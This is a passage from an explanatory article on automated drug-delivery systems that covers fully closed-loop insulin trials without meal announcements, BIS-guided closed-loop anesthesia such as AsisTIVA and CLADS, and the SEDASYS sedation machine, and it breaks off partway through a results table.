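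A real controller can start increasing insulin before it has confirmed that someone is eating, which narrows the gap. Still, *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* reports that even a partial "priming" bolus before a meal reduced high glucose afterward compared with a fully closed loop.

### From carbohydrate counting to no announcement

Carbohydrate counting gives the controller the most information. With a simple meal announcement, the user reports only that a meal is starting and perhaps its rough size. With optional announcement, the user decides at each meal whether to report it. With no announcement, the controller manages every meal from sensor data.

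Users of the iLet, made by Beta Bionics, announce a meal by choosing breakfast, lunch or dinner and reporting whether it is usual, larger or smaller for them. The controller learns how much insulin each choice needs. In the main trial, published in 2022, Russell and colleagues randomly assigned adults and children with type 1 diabetes to the iLet or to the care they already received, and HbA1c fell further with the iLet. This is good evidence that many people can manage without counting carbohydrates, but it doesn't show that they can stop announcing meals.

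*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes Pancreas4ALL, a small trial that compared three of these approaches directly. Sixteen adolescents at a camp used a locked version of AndroidAPS with carbohydrate counting, simple announcements and no announcements, for three days each. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05% with carbohydrate counting and 0.0% with the other two. The trial was too small and short to establish that the approaches are equivalent, and campers eat and exercise under more supervision than teenagers at home.

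OpenAPS users can switch approaches from one meal to the next. Lal and colleagues explain that this works because the algorithm doesn't adapt to a user's announcements. A controller that learns from announcements, as the iLet does, could learn the wrong doses if the user reported lunch only on some days.

### What counts as fully closed

Lal and colleagues describe three uses of the term "fully closed loop". Some people apply it to any system that works without meal announcements or manual boluses. Others reserve it for systems that need no user input, and a few for systems that operate without even human oversight. A controller that handles meals without announcements but requires the user to announce exercise is fully closed by the loosest definition and hybrid by the other two.

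In October 2026, Breakthrough T1D, the charity formerly called JDRF, published a consensus that updates its 2009 roadmap. According to Bellini, it requires a fully closed loop to perform without mandatory announcements of meals or activity, whatever technology the system uses. It then grades systems by time in tight range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 140 mg/dL:

| Class | Time in tight range | Exercise test |
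|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% | Not required |
| 2 | More than 70% | Not required |
| 1 | More than 90% | Not required |
| 1a | More than 90% | 30 minutes of moderate exercise with no time below 54 mg/dL |

Every class must also keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%, or about 14 minutes a day. Trials must enroll representative participants and show that the system reduces diabetes distress and improves quality of life among those who start with poor scores, without worsening either for everyone else. These rules make it harder for a manufacturer to qualify by testing only highly motivated people who eat little carbohydrate.

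In HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), Brynn Marks, the consensus's first author, says fear of hypoglycemia keeps many people from exercising. The exercise test applies only to the highest class because it is still somewhat aspirational. It starts with glucose in the tight range and at least two hours after any carbohydrate, so it does not cover the harder case of a run an hour after an unannounced lunch.

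The word "mandatory" leaves room for users who want to keep bolusing. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) reports that the consensus acknowledges that some patients may want to. The loop can still count as closed when a user chooses to give some of the insulin, because the system can manage meals without that help. The controller has authority over all the insulin, but the user is still entitled to act first.

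Evidence for full closure should come from a period in which participants neither bolus nor announce anything. If they may bolus whenever they like, good results could come from their boluses rather than the controller.

### Ways to manage without an announcement

An explicit meal-detection algorithm detects the start of a meal, estimates its size and gives insulin for it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one method that compares the glucose level, its rate of rise and its acceleration with limits set for the patient, and detects a meal when enough of these measures exceed their limits within five minutes. An implicit algorithm responds to the unexpected rise in glucose without identifying a meal.

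The studies in the review detected a median of 88% of meals, and a median of 93% of detections were real. For someone who eats three meals a day, such a detector would miss a meal about every three days and detect a nonexistent one about every five. If the controller gave 2 units of insulin for a nonexistent meal, glucose could fall by 100 mg/dL. Waiting for stronger evidence would prevent some false detections but delay doses for real meals. Much of the research uses simulated patients, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, so these medians may not hold in daily life.

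A controller that can predict when its user will eat could give some insulin before glucose rises. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts mealtimes from the previous 48 hours of pump data. It did better than simpler methods, even for people with irregular habits. But if the user skips a predicted meal, the early insulin could push glucose too low. Another option is a motion sensor on the wrist, which can detect the gestures of eating but not whether the person is eating pasta or salad.

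The University of Virginia group, whose neural-network controller ran for 20 hours in the hotel trial, has since moved to home testing. UVA Health's *AI, Full Automation Could Expand Artificial Pancreas to More Diabetes Patients* describes trials of a system that gives insulin around meals without user input.

Faster-acting insulin reduces the glucose peak after a late dose, and if it also wears off sooner, less remains active once the meal is over. It can then reduce both high and low glucose, which few improvements do. But a mistaken dose also takes effect sooner, and the controller's insulin-duration setting still has to match the insulin.

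A two-hormone system can dose insulin more aggressively because it can also deliver glucagon to raise glucose. If the glucagon runs out or its tubing blocks after the controller has given a large dose of insulin, the system can no longer counteract that dose. A careful design would reduce the insulin limits as soon as glucagon became unavailable, but this wouldn't affect insulin already delivered.

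Pramlintide and GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as semaglutide, slow stomach emptying, so glucose rises more gradually and the controller has longer to react. In studies that Lal and colleagues cite, pramlintide with simple meal announcements gave results comparable to carbohydrate counting. Slower digestion can cause hypoglycemia if insulin acts before the food raises glucose, and it may delay recovery when someone eats sugar to treat it. GLP-1 drugs often cause nausea and other digestive problems.

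SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. They carry little risk of low glucose by themselves, but they raise the risk of ketoacidosis, sometimes without the high glucose that would normally warn the user. Bellini notes that sensors measuring both glucose and ketones could revive interest in these drugs.

A controller tuned to a patient on one of these drugs may perform worse when the patient stops taking it. *Discontinuing Ozempic leads to time in range decline in type 1 diabetes* (Monostra, 2026) reports that adults who stopped semaglutide after a trial lost more time in range than those who had never taken it. A shortage or a change in insurance could therefore affect glucose control even if the pump, sensor and software worked perfectly.

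### Trials in type 1 diabetes

The best test of what meal announcements contribute is the CLOSE IT trial, because both groups used the same open-source system. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had adults announce their meals for 12 weeks, then randomly assigned 36 to stop and 37 to continue for another 12. Time in range at the end was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ranged from 6.2 points lower, about an hour and a half a day, to 1.7 points higher.

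Lal and colleagues report that leaving meals unannounced met the trial's criterion for being no worse than announcing them, and that the two groups ate similar amounts of carbohydrate. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, which may limit who the result applies to but also means that an unusually easy diet doesn't explain it.

Removing meal announcements lowered time in range more with MiniMed Vivera, a new algorithm from the company that makes the 780G. In a feasibility trial, 24 adults used it for three consecutive three-week phases. Bellini reports that time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they could choose. They spent about two fewer hours a day in range without announcements, and regained about a third of that time when they could choose. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% throughout.

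These participants already managed their diabetes very well, with an average HbA1c of 6.9% and about 83% time in range on the 780G. Vivera was no better than the 780G when they announced every meal. Its advance is that it works well without meal announcements, and the 73.8% time in range it achieved that way is better than many people get on hybrid systems. But careful users have the most to lose by not announcing meals, and the trial didn't include people with high HbA1c, who might benefit most.

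In its STRIVE trial, Insulet tested the Omnipod 6 algorithm in 98 people with type 1 diabetes and 34 with type 2. Participants used Omnipod 6 and Omnipod 5 for four weeks each, in random order. Among participants aged 14 and over with type 1, Insulet reports 77% time in range with Omnipod 6 and 73% with Omnipod 5. The glucose target was 100 mg/dL for Omnipod 6 and 110 mg/dL for Omnipod 5, so the lower target may account for some of the gain.

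In a further phase, participants aimed for no more than three boluses a day. Those aged 14 and over with type 1 gave 2.2 fewer boluses a day and still had 76% time in range and 54% time in tight range. The tight-range figure is above the consensus threshold for class 3, but participants were still giving boluses, so the trial doesn't show that Omnipod 6 meets it. Only 33 of the people with type 1 were 14 or over, and Insulet's announcement gives no glucose results for the 65 younger children. Insulet has finished enrolling the type 1 group for the follow-up, STRIVE 2. Participants in STRIVE 2 bolus fewer than four times a day and have missed their HbA1c goals, so it will be a better test of whether the system helps people who often skip boluses.

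Cambridge researchers have also tested CamAPS HX, a fully closed-loop app, in adults with type 1 diabetes and high HbA1c. Time in range was higher than with an ordinary pump and sensor but remained well below 70%.

Patients didn't wait for these products either. In a January 2026 review, Lal and colleagues, including OpenAPS founder Dana Lewis, wrote that OpenAPS-based systems were the only real-world option for going without meal announcements, because regulators had not cleared a commercial system for this use. They acknowledge drawbacks, including settings that few clinicians know how to adjust. They also warn that people who no longer announce meals may forget to announce exercise, or may exercise less because it is the main thing they still have to report.

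### Trials in type 2 diabetes

The first CamAPS HX trial in type 2 diabetes enrolled 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68. They used the app for 20 days and their usual insulin for another 20, in random order. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that time in range was 52.8% with the app and 37.7% without it, a difference of 15.1 points (95% confidence interval, 8.0 to 22.2). Time below 70 mg/dL was very low in both periods. One person had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

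*Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton et al., 2023) used a similar design with 26 adults whose HbA1c averaged 9.0%. Each person spent eight weeks on the app and eight on standard insulin therapy with a glucose sensor whose readings they couldn't see. The comparison measures the effect of the whole system, including the visible glucose readings, so it can't isolate the effect of automating insulin for meals.

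More broadly, the meta-analysis *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* found that, in randomized trials, closed loops reduced time with high glucose by about five hours a day compared with conventional insulin delivery. Time with low glucose fell by less than two minutes a day, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Insulet is developing a separate fully closed loop for type 2 diabetes, which needs neither mealtime boluses nor starting settings. In the EVOLUTION 3 feasibility study, 36 adults with an average HbA1c of 8.1% reached 64% time in range, which Insulet reports as a 12-point improvement. Their average insulin use fell from 86 to 58 units a day without weight gain, and they spent 0.15% of the time in hypoglycemia. These figures come from a company release about a small study, so they justify a larger trial but are only weak evidence of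 how well the system works.

That trial is EVOLVE, a randomized comparison with standard therapy in up to 350 adults at up to 40 US sites. Insulet designed it for people aged 18 to 75 who take background insulin, with or without mealtime doses. In its third-quarter results, Insulet (2026) announced that enrollment was complete. The company plans to apply for 510(k) clearance in 2027 and to start selling the system in 2028.

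### What should a fully closed loop have to beat?

CLOSE IT compared full automation with the same system used with meal announcements, while EVOLVE compares it with standard therapy, so a fully automated system could fail the test in CLOSE IT and easily pass the one in EVOLVE.

The case for the stricter standard is that users may take a clearance as permission to stop announcing meals. Someone like the Vivera participants would then lose about two hours a day in range for the sake of convenience. Manufacturers can also make a mediocre controller look good by comparing it with poor care. The case against it is that people who skip most lunchtime boluses don't get the results of a diligent hybrid user, so withholding a better system until it matches those results would leave them with worse control.

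The consensus sets fixed thresholds, which avoids the need to choose a comparator. Bellini equates the 50% tight-range minimum with roughly 70% time in range. By that conversion, Vivera's 73.8% without announcements would meet the minimum and CLOSE IT's 66% would fall slightly short, even though stopping announcements did less harm in CLOSE IT. CLOSE IT's participants started with less time in range. Whether a system meets a fixed threshold therefore depends partly on whom the trial enrolls, which makes the consensus's requirement for representative participants important.

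For type 1 diabetes, systems that work without meal announcements need to be compared with both hybrid systems and the care people currently receive. Hybrid systems are widely available and many users do well on them, so a person deciding whether to stop announcing meals should know how much glucose control they are likely to lose. People with high HbA1c need a comparison with the care they actually receive. Breakthrough T1D has funded a study that makes this comparison. The study also includes exercise and unannounced meals, and aims to show that the system works in racial and ethnic groups underrepresented in past research. If a system keeps announcements optional, a regulator can reasonably clear it based on the comparison with current care and require the label to report the comparison with hybrid systems.

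In type 2 diabetes, it is fairer to judge a system without meal announcements mainly by whether it improves on existing care. Insulet estimates that well below 5% of the 5.5 million Americans with type 2 diabetes who need insulin use automated delivery, so few would be giving up a well-run hybrid system. Primary care practices, which treat most people with type 2 diabetes, may also have little time to teach carbohydrate counting or adjust pump settings.

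The risks are usually lower too. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so ketoacidosis is less likely if delivery stops. Many are also resistant to insulin, so a given overdose lowers their glucose less. But an older person on dialysis can be very vulnerable to hypoglycemia, and a system that improves time in range but causes severe lows more often should fail whichever comparison the trial uses.

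## Closed-loop anesthesia under an anesthesiologist's supervision

In closed-loop anesthesia, the machine adjusts the drug while a trained specialist stays with the patient and can take over at once. A fully closed insulin loop, by contrast, has to be safe with nobody watching it, because its user may be asleep.

An anesthesiologist has much more information than an insulin user at home. She can check blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen on separate monitors and watch what the surgeon is doing. She can also support the patient's breathing if a drug stops it, but she has less time to act. Someone whose insulin pump stops has hours before ketoacidosis develops, while a patient whose propofol stops during surgery may begin to wake within minutes.

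AsisTIVA, a Japanese system, controls propofol, the opioid painkiller remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), a review by Japan's device regulator, PMDA, lists the faults that may require manual control: lost data from the monitors or pumps, a software or computer failure, and a broken pump or monitor. If the computer fails, the anesthesiologist can still read the monitors and run the pumps by hand. The approval requires the manufacturer to ensure users are experienced anesthesiologists who have learned how the system works and what to do in an emergency.

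PMDA also objected to the proposed name, "Robotic Anesthesia Software", because it could suggest that the product replaced anesthesiologists. The approved name calls it software for "Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia", which avoids the kind of confusion that "artificial pancreas" caused.

### From brain waves to a propofol rate

Most of these systems use the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical signal, recorded by electrodes on the forehead. As propofol takes effect, brain waves become larger and slower. In very deep anesthesia, the signal alternates between bursts of activity and near silence, a pattern called burst suppression. The monitor combines several such features into a weighted score, from 100 for a fully awake person to 0 for a flat signal. BIS is therefore a statistical estimate of how deeply unconscious someone is, and its manufacturer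 has not published the full formula.

Controllers usually aim for a BIS between 40 and 60. A patient above that range is more likely to be aware of the operation. A BIS below it means anesthesia is deeper than necessary, according to *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020). The exact target varies. AsisTIVA aims for 45, and its main trial counted anything from 35 to 55 as appropriate.

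To calculate a dose, AsisTIVA fits an S-shaped curve to the patient's BIS readings and the estimated propofol concentration in the brain. A simple curve of this kind is

BIS = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (C − C₅₀)))

where C is the concentration, C₅₀ is the concentration at which this patient's BIS would be 50, and k sets how steeply BIS falls. Suppose k is 1 and C₅₀ is 3 micrograms per milliliter. A BIS of 45 then requires a concentration of 3.2. If the patient's BIS is 55 at that concentration, they are less sensitive than the curve predicted. Refitting the curve to this reading moves C₅₀ to 3.4 and the required concentration to 3.6. The software then uses a model of how propofol spreads through the body, as in target-controlled infusion, to find the pump rate that should reach 3.6. Fitting the curve to many readings keeps one odd value from changing the dose this much.

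### What BIS leaves out

An unconscious patient's body still responds to surgery, typically with a faster heart rate and higher blood pressure. BIS doesn't measure this response directly, and PMDA noted that no established index of pain relief existed. AsisTIVA calculates the remifentanil dose from BIS and the way remifentanil and the sedative strengthen each other. It therefore can't control remifentanil automatically while the anesthesiologist gives the sedative by hand.

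BIS is also a poor guide to whether a patient will move, because movement in response to surgery arises largely in the spinal cord. It does not measure blood pressure, which propofol lowers. If a patient is bleeding heavily and has a BIS of 62, a controller that uses only BIS will add propofol and may lower the pressure further. An anesthesiologist might accept lighter anesthesia for a few minutes while replacing the lost blood.

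The BIS reading lags behind changes in the patient's state, and it can also be wrong. Forehead muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps with the fast waves of an awake brain, so muscle tension can raise BIS and lead the controller to give too much propofol. Muscle relaxants remove that activity and can lower BIS even in someone who is awake but paralyzed. Electrocautery, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, adds noise to the signal. In AsisTIVA's trial, anesthesiologists judged the level of sedation themselves whenever the monitor's signal quality score fell below 80.

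Some drugs make BIS an unreliable measure of unconsciousness. Ketamine deepens anesthesia but can raise BIS, so a controller may give more propofol to a patient who already has enough. AsisTIVA's manufacturer argued that other painkillers shouldn't cause an overdose or underdose, because the controller would adjust propofol according to the resulting BIS. That argument works only if BIS still reflects how unconscious the patient is. PMDA accepted that the immediate risk was low but required a warning that no evidence supported using the system with drugs not used in the trial.

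### The main research systems

CLADS, an Indian system, is the propofol controller described earlier that allows for delays in the monitor and the drug. It takes a BIS reading every five seconds, according to ICU Management & Practice (2016). Its developers also tested it in open-heart surgery, with 22 patients on CLADS and 22 under manual control. *Robotic Anesthesia* reports that the CLADS group needed less propofol to become unconscious and had more stable blood pressure.

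Ngai Liu, Marc Fischler and their colleagues in France built a controller for both propofol and remifentanil. They assumed that BIS changes during surgery because the surgery becomes more or less painful. If BIS is slightly off target, the controller adjusts only remifentanil; if the gap is larger, it adjusts both drugs. In 2011, HealthDay's *Automated Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective* reported that the controller maintained BIS better than manual control did. In *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (2024), Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues tested an Italian system that also gives both drugs.

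When Joosten and colleagues used the French controller, they limited the propofol target to between 0.5 and 3 micrograms per milliliter. The patient in the earlier example, who needed 3.6, would have required more remifentanil or an anesthesiologist to override the system. The lower limit means the controller won't stop propofol completely by itself, which an anesthesiologist may want to do if the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses.

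McSleepy, from McGill University in Montreal, controls a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. It estimates the need for pain relief from heart rate and blood pressure. In a 2013 randomized trial, Thomas Hemmerling and colleagues found that it kept patients closer to its targets than manual control did. The University of British Columbia's iControl-RP adjusts propofol and remifentanil using a different brain-wave index. Researchers there also studied automatic control of propofol while a clinician set the remifentanil concentration. Görges, van Heusden and colleagues explain in *Response to noxious stimuli in closed-loop controlled propofol anesthesia* that little was known about how well such control limits the body's response to specific painful stimuli.

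### How well they stay on target

The largest CLADS trial, *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016), randomly assigned 242 adults at six Indian sites to automatic or manual propofol. BIS stayed within 10 points of the target 81% of the time with CLADS and 55% with manual control. Results differed significantly between sites under manual control but not with CLADS. This consistency may be as useful as the higher average, because patients usually can't choose an anesthesiologist who is good at holding BIS steady.

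*Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Greco, 2017), a meta-analysis of 12 randomized trials with 1,284 patients, found that closed loops increased time at the target depth by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 7 to 23). The benefit varied widely between trials, probably in part because the manual groups differed. A controller has less of an advantage over an anesthesiologist who adjusts propofol every few minutes.

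Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, separated the effect of feedback from that of better pumps. In their Chinese trial, 180 patients received target-controlled propofol through the same infusion system, with the loop either open or closed. As the title indicates, closing the loop improved control. Hua, Du and colleagues (2024) later studied younger patients in a randomized multicenter trial, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*.

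AsisTIVA's trial enrolled 123 adults at five Japanese sites. PMDA's report gives the average share of operating time that patients spent at the intended levels:

| | AsisTIVA | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain relief | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| All three at once | 87.2% | 65.2% |

Most of the 22-point advantage in the last row comes from muscle relaxation. The trial counted only one exact level of relaxation as appropriate, and an anesthesiologist might not try to hold a patient at that level if the surgeon doesn't need it. Pain relief was treated as adequate unless blood pressure and heart rate rose suddenly by 20%, and both groups scored almost 100%, so this measure can't show which method relieves pain better.

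The researchers excluded one patient from this analysis because someone had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order. They found the mistake before inserting the breathing tube. People still have to connect the right drug to the right pump.

Automating one drug doesn't ensure good control of another. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a 2025 randomized trial in burn surgery, tested a system that adjusted remifentanil automatically using an index of the body's response to pain. BIS was on target only 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, BIS was below 40 more than half the time.

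### Do patients do better?

These trials mostly measure how well a controller regulates its target variable. This is a fair test of the engineering, but patients care about waking safely, recovering quickly and thinking clearly afterward.

The evidence on waking times is mixed, and the differences are small. Greco's meta-analysis found that closed loops shortened recovery by about 1.6 minutes. In the AsisTIVA trial, patients on the automatic system opened their eyes 9.4 minutes after propofol stopped, compared with 8.4 minutes for patients under manual control. Greco's meta-analysis also found that closed loops used less propofol to put patients to sleep but no less in total.

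Joosten and colleagues tested for a more important benefit, better cognition after surgery. They randomly assigned 90 patients aged 60 or over to manual care or to three simultaneous closed loops for anesthesia, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and not changed in the closed-loop group. The estimated difference was one point (95% confidence interval, 0 to 3). According to Research Square, the manual group's decline persisted at three months, but the other cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups.

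Patients in the closed-loop group spent less time with a BIS below 40, and time in very deep anesthesia correlated with a decline in the cognitive score. But Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show which of the three loops helped. Investigators managed every closed-loop patient, while staff outside the study managed the controls. Every closed-loop patient also had continuous monitoring of blood flow from the heart, which was optional in the manual group. The difference could reflect closer attention or better monitoring as well as automation. Several of the investigators had financial ties to companies that develop such systems, although those companies didn't fund the trial.

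The benefit of staying close to a particular BIS is also uncertain. In the Balanced Anaesthesia trial, published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 older patients having major surgery to a BIS target of 35 or 50. Deaths within a year did not differ significantly between the groups. If a 15-point difference in the target has little effect on survival, holding BIS a few points closer to 50 is unlikely to affect it much.

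The trials provide good evidence that closed loops hold BIS closer to a target than typical manual control does, but only weak evidence that this benefits patients. A small benefit to cognition is plausible, but testing it would require a larger trial that gives both groups the same staff and monitors.

### Why inhaled anesthetics came first in the United States

According to FDA's *Et Control*, the agency approved GE Healthcare's End-tidal Control for adults on March 17, 2022. The software controls anesthetics that patients inhale as vapor mixed with oxygen and other gases. Gas at the end of an exhaled breath comes from deep in the lungs, so its anesthetic concentration is a good guide to the concentration in the blood. The clinician sets targets for exhaled anesthetic and oxygen, and the software measures each breath and adjusts the gas flow and vaporizer to reach them.

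This system has less authority than a BIS-guided one because it only holds a drug concentration steady, while the anesthesiologist decides whether that concentration is enough for the patient. The FDA's approval describes the software as making "multiple, limited adjustments". The system resembles target-controlled infusion, but it uses a measured concentration instead of an estimated one.

The US trial's analysis included 208 patients. Innolitics' *Et Control* reports that the software kept exhaled concentrations within acceptable limits at least as well as manual control and reached new settings faster. The trial found no serious adverse events caused by the device. Steady control at low gas flow also wastes less anesthetic, which is a practical reason to buy the software. NICE, which advises England's health service, described a randomized trial of 200 patients that found a significant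 reduction in anesthetic use.

Even this modest loop reached American hospitals long after clinicians elsewhere began using it in 2010. GE was already selling it in 101 countries when the US approved it. GE Healthcare (2022) announced that it was the only manufacturer approved to offer this kind of control in the United States.

BIS-guided intravenous control reached the market in Japan instead. Nihon Kohden launched AsisTIVA in July 2023, according to AMED, the Japanese agency that funded its development. Minote, Kakuta and Tanaka (2025) called it the only automated program to have become both practical and commercially viable, which implies that no American equivalent had done so by then. The FDA had earlier approved SEDASYS, but for sedation during procedures, not general anesthesia for surgery.

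Several differences probably explain the lag. A gas sensor measures the anesthetic itself, whereas BIS is an indirect estimate that other drugs can distort, so the manufacturer of a BIS-guided system has to show that the estimate is reliable enough to control doses. End-tidal Control runs on a single company's anesthesia machine, while an intravenous loop has to connect a brain monitor, several pumps and separate software. American anesthesiologists also went decades without the commercial target-controlled infusion pumps that their colleagues elsewhere used, so a closed loop would have been a bigger change for them.

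### Liability, lost skills and rare emergencies

If an automatic system gives too much propofol, the anesthesiologist may get the blame for a dose she didn't choose. The usual justification is that she was present and could have intervened. That is reasonable if the patient's blood pressure was falling for ten minutes, but less so if a hidden software error caused a large dose within seconds. It would be fair to hold the anesthesiologist responsible for choosing a suitable patient and responding to visible problems, and the manufacturer responsible for faults that a competent user couldn't detect, though courts may divide responsibility differently. Detailed records would help establish what happened, and Joosten and colleagues' system logged BIS and pump data every five seconds.

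Anesthesiologists who rarely adjust propofol may become worse at it. Defenders can reply that supervising a loop leaves most of the specialist's work unchanged, including managing the airway and treating low blood pressure. That reply is weaker for trainees, who may never learn the skill. AsisTIVA's trial used only anesthesiologists who could already manage intravenous anesthesia independently, so it doesn't show how well someone trained mainly on automatic systems would take over. Hospitals could require trainees to adjust propofol by hand in a minimum number of cases.

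The most serious objection is that the trials are too small to measure how often rare emergencies occur. AsisTIVA had no malfunctions in 60 patients, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. PMDA required a follow-up study of 150 patients, but even if none of them had a malfunction, the rate could still be about 2%. Japan performs about 2.38 million operations under general anesthesia a year, so if every operation used such a system, a fault in one of every 10,000 would affect about 238 patients a year.

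PMDA dealt with some of this uncertainty by excluding pregnant women and patients with life-threatening illness, heart surgery or deliberate cooling. Only two of the trial's AsisTIVA patients had severe systemic disease, so PMDA requires half of the follow-up patients to have it. The other safeguard is the anesthesiologist, who may notice a problem the software doesn't detect. But she may pay less attention after hours of smooth automatic control, and none of these trials was designed to measure how quickly anesthesiologists notice a fault and take over.

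Keeping a specialist in the room limits how much labor the machine can save. Japan has only about 11,700 anesthesiologists, or one for every 200 operations a year, and the manufacturer presented AsisTIVA partly as a response to that shortage. PMDA replied that the system was unlikely to shorten anesthesiologists' hours, because they still had to supervise it. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* suggests that one anesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. This would save more labor but remove the safeguard that AsisTIVA's approval depends on. An anesthesiologist in a control room can't open a blocked airway, and two patients may need her at the same time.

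## SEDASYS: sedation without an anesthesiologist

AsisTIVA can raise a patient's propofol dose by itself, but an anesthesiologist has to supervise it. SEDASYS, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon Endo-Surgery, had less control over the drug because it could not exceed the rate a clinician had set. But it was meant to let hospitals give propofol without an anesthesiologist in the room.

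The makers of SEDASYS designed it for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or the stomach. In the United States, a nurse directed by the gastroenterologist could sedate these patients with a benzodiazepine such as midazolam and an opioid. Propofol works better and wears off sooner, but its label restricts it to people trained in general anesthesia, because a little too much can leave a patient unresponsive and unable to breathe properly. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that using anesthesiologists for low-risk endoscopies costs the country hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

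### What the machine could decide

The clinician first entered a propofol rate of no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). For a person weighing 70 kg, that limit is 5.25 milligrams a minute. According to FDA's summary of the evidence, the machine calculated a loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then ran the chosen rate. The clinician could raise the rate but had to wait three minutes between increases.

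The patient held a handset that vibrated while a recorded voice asked the patient to squeeze it. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine restricted further increases in the dose. The test is sensible because a moderately sedated patient still responds to voice or touch, while a deeply sedated one may not.

The machine also measured breathing, blood oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure, and had two levels of alarm. In a yellow alarm, triggered for example when oxygen saturation fell to 92%, the machine suspended the propofol and restarted it at a lower rate once the problem cleared. A red alarm for apnea (a pause in breathing) or very low oxygen stopped the drug until the clinician restarted it by hand. Red alarms for heart rate or blood pressure did not change the dose. Blood pressure can drop as a reflex response to the procedure, and cutting the sedative may then be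 the wrong response.

A button that gave extra propofol for painful moments bypassed most of these safeguards. Each press delivered 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, and the clinician could press it at most once every 90 seconds. In a 70-kg patient, one press gave 17.5 milligrams, which the infusion would have taken more than three minutes to deliver at its initial cap. Pressing the button at every opportunity would have added about 167 µg/kg/min, more than twice that cap. FDA reports that the machine allowed these doses even when the patient had low oxygen, apnea or no response, although it issued a warning during an alarm. Lin and colleagues, who used the machine, write that such conditions blocked the doses. FDA's account is more detailed and is probably right for the version in the main trial. In that trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies and gave 27% of the propofol that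 way.

An anesthesiologist who sedates a patient does several jobs, and the machine took over only some of them:

| Job | Who did it with SEDASYS |
|---|---|
| Choose the rate and any increase | Gastroenterologist and nurse |
| Calculate the loading dose | Machine |
| Watch the patient | Machine and a team member with no other duties |
| Reduce or stop the drug | Machine or team |
| Open a blocked airway | Team, with an anesthesia professional on call |

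Most of the anesthesiologist's judgment therefore passed to other people. The machine could stop the propofol within seconds, but the drug takes minutes to wear off, and in that time someone may have to lift the patient's chin or help them breathe with a mask.

### Does it count as a closed loop?

Specialists disagree about whether SEDASYS was a closed-loop system. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* calls it one, but Lin and colleagues write that it is not, because it could never increase drug delivery on its own. In *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, Egan, an anesthesiologist who advised the manufacturer, describes a pump and a set of monitors linked by an alarm system that can interrupt or constrain delivery. The FDA's term was "semi-autonomous control".

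SEDASYS was a closed loop by the broad definition because it cut the propofol when the patient's oxygen fell, then measured whether oxygen recovered. But the loop worked in only one direction, like that of an insulin pump that can only suspend delivery. SEDASYS had no target depth of sedation, and the clinician had to judge whether the patient was comfortable.

Lin and colleagues' claim is also slightly inaccurate, because when the machine restarted propofol after a yellow alarm, it raised the rate from zero without anyone's approval. The actual limit was the rate the clinician had chosen. The machine was less restricted with oxygen, which it raised from 2 liters a minute to 8 when saturation fell below 96%, and to 12 at 88% or less.

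Letting a machine lower a dose but not raise it is safest when underdosing does little harm and someone will notice it quickly. Sedation for a colonoscopy meets both conditions, since an undersedated patient will usually complain or move. Insulin delivery fits less well, because a long suspension can cause ketoacidosis while the user sleeps. Even in sedation, the restriction doesn't prevent an overdose that a clinician orders, because the machine can only react once the patient's breathing or responsiveness has begun to decline.

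### The pivotal trial

In 2007, eight US sites randomly assigned 1,000 adults to SEDASYS or to a benzodiazepine with an opioid. Nurses without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs in both groups. Anesthesiologists had attended every procedure in two earlier studies with 96 patients, and the FDA considered the results good enough to run the main trial without anesthesiologists.

The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%, with lower scores being better. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score about 100 (5 percentage points times 20 seconds).

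| | SEDASYS | Benzodiazepine and opioid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
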